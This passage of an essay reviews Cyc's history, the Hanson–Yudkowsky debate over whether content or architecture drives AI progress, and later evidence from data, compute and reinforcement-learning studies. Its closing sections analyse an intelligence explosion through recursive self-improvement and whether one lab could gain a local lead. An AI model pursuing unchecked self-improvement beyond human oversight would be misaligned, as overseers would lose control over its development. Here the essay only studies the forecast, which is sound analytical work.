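The best evidence that Cyc's common-sense knowledge mattered comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors used Cyc to find patients for clinical studies. Lenat reported in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, about half a per cent of the knowledge base, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already there. Lenat had promised this kind of reuse from the beginning. The evidence would be more convincing if someone had also tried the same queries on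 a system without Cyc's general knowledge.

Cyc's other strength is that users can check its reasoning. In another project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links, many of them spurious, between patients' mutations and their diseases. Cyc looked for a chain of causes behind each link. For example, a mutation might affect a nearby gene, which affects a protein and, several steps later, the patient's bones. Such a chain often implied something else, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D. Researchers could look for this in the patients' records, which could show that the chain was wrong.

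Researchers quoted in Marcus's obituary of Lenat also said that Cyc had influenced their work. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades, wrote that companies now commonly have knowledge bases with a billion facts, but Cyc's could still express more of the range of human thought. Muktha Ananda, a director at Google, said that Cyc had inspired her work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things.

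Outsiders had few chances to judge Cyc for themselves. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram recalls that Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, and eventually said, "I'm worried you're going to think it's bogus". Wolfram wanted to try Cyc on word problems, such as how many marbles Mary has left after three of her seven fall down a drain. His own software could do the arithmetic but had no information about what happens to marbles in drains. They never ran the test. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the project's aims, describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm" and suggests that its closed nature may be one reason.

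### Joining Cyc to language models

Lenat's last paper, written with Marcus, was about language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. The two argued that these models produce plausible statements rather than reliably correct ones, and that Cyc's strengths and weaknesses were nearly the reverse. They conceded that chatbots were faster than Cyc and better at conversation.

They suggested several ways of combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's answers and reject false ones, or supply an explicit argument for an answer that the model couldn't justify. It could draw further conclusions from a conversation and pass them to the model. It could also generate millions or billions of statements too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, for training future models. Wolfram suspected that language models could already produce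 many of the statements in Cyc, which would make this training data less useful.

The most ambitious proposal was for a language model to translate English into Cyc's formal language. Lenat's team had tried this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The test sentence was a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day in September 2022. The output looked right at first glance, but it made the date the thing that touched the object and left out "you". Lenat and Marcus thought it might still be easier for Cyc to repair such a draft than to start from the English alone. To improve the drafts, they proposed that Cyc put one of its own assertions into English and the model translate it back, with the original serving as the correct answer for the model to learn from.

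If this worked, Cyc could finally expand its knowledge from any text the model could read. But Lenat had argued for decades that a machine can't learn to understand language without a large store of hand-entered knowledge. Liu points out that he was now relying on a system that had learned without one to do the hardest part of reading. The paper includes no test of the combined system beyond that one sentence.

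### After Lenat

Lenat died in August 2023, about a month after finishing the paper. He and Marcus had also written nearly 40,000 words of a longer, unfinished work on what Cyc had taught him, including why it failed when it did and what he wished he had done differently.

Other researchers have since taken up Lenat's aim. In *A community‐driven vision for a new knowledge resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru, Bennett and colleagues (2025) argue that AI still lacks a general, verifiable and widely available source of knowledge. Drawing on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, they propose an open framework in which many contributors would follow shared conventions to build modules of knowledge for practical uses. Lenat had insisted on building everything within one project because he thought that separately built knowledge bases would never fit together. The new proposal depends on shared conventions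 being enough to make the modules fit together.

The article's introduction describes the Cyc project as continuing "to this day", and Cycorp's website still describes the company as a machine-reasoning business in Austin. Little public information is available about what it is doing in 2026. The last release of Cyc on public record, version 6.1, dates from November 2017. After finishing the 2025 history, Liu wrote to Cycorp to ask how big the knowledge base was, who ran the company and whether anyone had tested Cyc on standard benchmarks, but got no reply.

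## Did later AI show that content matters more than architecture?

Hanson's post was wrong about Cyc but closer to right about the importance of content. Language models, which overtook Cyc, owe much of their ability to the content they were trained on. But that content was ordinary text, and learning from it required a new architecture and a huge amount of computing power.

### The three claims about Cyc

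Hanson thought it reasonable that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until machines could read, but hand entry proved unnecessary. A language model begins as a network of random numbers. During training it predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right token slightly more likely. After billions of repetitions the model predicts well, which requires it to pick up regularities about the world as well as about grammar. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, without anyone first entering facts such as that pens are smaller than boxes. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts a public copy of that collection at about nine billion tokens.

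Knowledge made by hand has since come back, but where Lenat wanted people to teach the machine so that it could later read, the labs have the machine read first and then pay people to teach it. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Surge AI, a company that hires people to write and grade training material, had revenue of over a billion dollars.

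Hanson also expected serious projects to import Cyc's assertions. He was right that developers would want all the human knowledge they could get, but the web had far more of it than Cyc. Even GPT-2 was trained on nine billion tokens, whereas Cyc had only 30 million assertions three years later. Cyc found some outside users, such as Ken Forbus's group at Northwestern, but the 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judged that the most advanced systems have "zero need" of Cyc's knowledge.

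His third prediction, that machines would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary writing, did worst. Cyc's own engine could use Cyc's assertions from the start, so the prediction is only interesting for other machines, and they learned to use ordinary writing first. GPT-3 wrote fluent English in 2020 but had trouble when Lenat's team asked it to translate a sentence into Cyc's language. A formal notation removes ambiguity, but a model trained on billions of sentences can learn to resolve most of it from context.

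The review scored predictions by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by later events. It called Yudkowsky "obviously right" about Cyc, though it acknowledged that Cycorp still had customers and that people can audit Cyc's conclusions in a way they can't audit a neural network's. But Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen what would replace Cyc. One commenter thought he had the better of the debate but considered his dismissal of very large, simple neural networks a major mistake.

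### Renaming a language model's words

Yudkowsky's renaming test doesn't by itself separate Cyc from a language model. Software converts each token into an arbitrary number, so the model never receives the word "cat". If engineers shuffled the numbers before training and used the new numbering throughout, the model would learn just as well. If they shuffled the numbers after training and moved each token's stored values to match, the model would make the same predictions under the new numbers. In that sense, a language model passes the test, as do Deep Blue and Cyc.

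Once their symbols are renamed, the three assertions about Socrates fit a poodle equally well. Training adjusts a language model to how each token behaves across billions of contexts, and very few other assignments of meaning to the tokens would fit all of those contexts. A commenter made this argument from cryptography for Cyc in 2008, but it works much better for a system trained on that much text.

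Language models and Cyc also differ in how well they can use what they have stored, as Marcello's objection from the same thread suggests. Once someone restores the table that links numbers to words, a language model can write a program or answer a question that its developers never thought of. Cyc had all its English names and still often needed its staff to add a rule or reasoning module. Developers have also connected language models to images without enormous difficulty, as the review notes, so the learned symbols can be tied to something besides other symbols.

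### Data, algorithms and computing power

Knowledge could have been the bottleneck even if Cyc was a poor source of it. Patel and Han tested something close to that broader claim. They collected published recipes for building a model and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models using combinations of old and new recipes and text, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

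The text improved partly because there was more of it, but much of the improvement came from selection. By 2025, people who assembled the text were training separate programs to predict which pages would make a model better.

Patel and Han warn that careful selection probably matters less for large models, which have room for almost anything. They also think better recipes helped mainly by stopping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment on small models can't measure. Their comparison starts with GPT-2, which already had the most important architectural change of the period.

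That change was the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The LSTM, a leading design for language before it, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on the earlier ones. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of small sizes and compared how much computation each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the Transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one.

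Since the gap widened with scale, Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, where it reached 352 times. A better split of the budget between larger models and more text gave a further factor of 3.7, and smaller refinements gave 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, so each one's share of the total has to be worked out from logarithms:

```
log(352) / log(3360) ≈ 0.72
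```

On this estimate, a single change of architecture produced 72 per cent of the measured progress in algorithms. That fits Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few deep insights much better than Hanson's view that it comes from many small ones. But the estimate is fragile because, as Epoch AI points out, it extends the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, and the second-largest gain came from the discovery that developers had been training their larger models on too little text.

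The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Architecture looks decisive if the comparison starts before the Transformer, but most of the gain comes from data if it starts afterwards. Neither result supports the view that architecture is overrated in general, because the Transformer let developers make good use of so much text.

Computing power is a third factor, besides content and architecture. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from computing power, techniques shared across the field, and techniques particular to one developer. Among the best models, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The computation behind the top model rose almost 5,000-fold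 over the period, while shared techniques improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

This looks like a defeat for both content and architecture, but it depends on how Mertens and colleagues calculated computing power:

```
computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens
```

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. Doubling the training text doubles the "computation", so the study counts the benefit of the extra content as a benefit of computing power. Almost all of these models were Transformers, so the study can't measure how much the Transformer architecture contributed.

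How a system learns is also part of architecture as Hanson and Yudkowsky used the word, and here too a new method has made a large difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. On a general index of capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its flagship models on the same base for 18 months and improved them only by further training of this kind.

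Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, gives content some of the credit even here. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful behaviour, so it needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and language models reached that point by training on better text. This is close to Lenat's view that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows. It is probably the best evidence that his diagnosis was partly right, although he was wrong about where the knowledge would have to come from.

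### What Hanson and Yudkowsky made of it

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as support for his view. This Google DeepMind program learned in 2017 to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. He said it "entirely discarded" centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without much content. Go also has exact rules, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs by playing itself. The review notes that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a video game with hidden information, needed human games to get started.

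Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued for, while Hanson had expected systems to need separate training in many domains. The review's author couldn't find the argument Yudkowsky remembered making in the debate. The closest passage was about how many different things a human-level AI could do, which doesn't imply a simple design.

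But a commenter on the review made a similar complaint about Hanson, arguing that he admired Cyc because he thought intelligence would take a lot of custom engineering for different skills, which is nothing like training one simple network on more and more chips. The reviewer replied that the Cyc quotation was part of the reason for awarding that section to Yudkowsky, and agreed that Hanson had expected skills to be harder to acquire. The criticism seems fair to the 2008 post, which endorsed coding knowledge by hand. By 2011 Hanson was crediting success to cheap hardware and old methods, which describes what happened next much better.

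Yudkowsky's prediction about hardware did badly. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. He has since acknowledged that many of the interesting results came from huge amounts of computation, but he attributes this to the limits of the researchers rather than to a basic fact about computer science. The review scored this prediction in Hanson's favour, left the importance of human content undecided, and put Hanson slightly ahead overall.

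### Can AI systems share what they know?

The review also supported Hanson's position on whether AI systems can exchange content. This matters for Foom because if a system can't pass on what it learns, only that system will benefit.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the designs at AI conferences varied so much that he could hardly imagine any two of them sharing knowledge. Nor could developers buy a standard database of ready-made thoughts to plug into a new system. He argued that even a shared design wouldn't make knowledge transferable. If two AIs with the same design each saw an apple for the first time and built further ideas on their own concept of it, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. He expected sharing to become harder as systems grew more sophisticated, at least for a while.

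Hanson answered that new technologies start out in a wide variety of forms, such as steam-powered cars, and then converge on whatever works. He expected AI designs to converge too, and commercial developers to follow common standards, which would make sharing easier.

Designs did largely converge on the Transformer. The reviewer adds that developers routinely reuse one network's internal representations in another, and can merge two image generators by averaging their weights if the two share an architecture and training data. One critic in the comments objected that two language models cannot exchange knowledge directly, and another that labs mostly retrain from scratch and throw the old model away. A third commenter replied that averaging also works for language models, but conceded that the models must share a starting point and early training.

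Yudkowsky was largely right that thoughts are hard to transplant from one mind to another. But developers found a way around this, called distillation, in which they train a new model on the outputs of an old one. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits distillation with most of the recent reduction in the cost of running models. For the argument about Foom, it makes little difference whether a rival copies the thoughts or learns to produce the same answers. Distillation does require access to the outputs, however, so a company that kept its best model to itself, like Hanson's imaginary UberTool, could prevent rivals from distilling it.

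### What follows for Foom

Hanson argued that Foom is less plausible because architecture is overrated. The Transformer complicates that argument. It was one powerful insight, but Google published it, other labs adopted it, and its advantage grew as they spent more on chips. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power. That supports Hanson's objection to the idea that Foom would be local, even though he underrated architecture.

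The need for content may also slow AI progress less than Hanson supposed. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training text are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. A machine could filter the text in different ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that data shortages would slow runaway progress but probably wouldn't stop it.

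People who model the question today ask whether research effort improves AI software enough for self-improvement to keep accelerating. Roughly, if doubling the total effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each round of improvement comes sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, the process fades, like Yudkowsky's chain reaction with too few neutrons. Epoch AI reports that estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

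The estimates may overstate how much progress is possible without new chips, because some innovations only help in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for growth in computing power to distort the figures much.

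In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be important without speeding up overall progress, if each advance also takes more work than the last.

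*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines data OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predicted text from the company's own codebase, which the models had not seen in training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

This acceleration could be the beginning of self-improvement, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of human research progress at once. Until someone rules that out, the acceleration is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

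The labs' rates of improvement also bear on whether AI progress is "local". *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, compares the labs on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the nearest thing yet to Yudkowsky's "master trick" for producing content gave OpenAI a lead of about a year before Anthropic had it too.

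Hanson's reassurance about safety has held up less well than his doubts about a local leap. It applied only to systems that do nothing but draw conclusions and ask questions, so it does not cover today's AI agents, which run code and operate websites.
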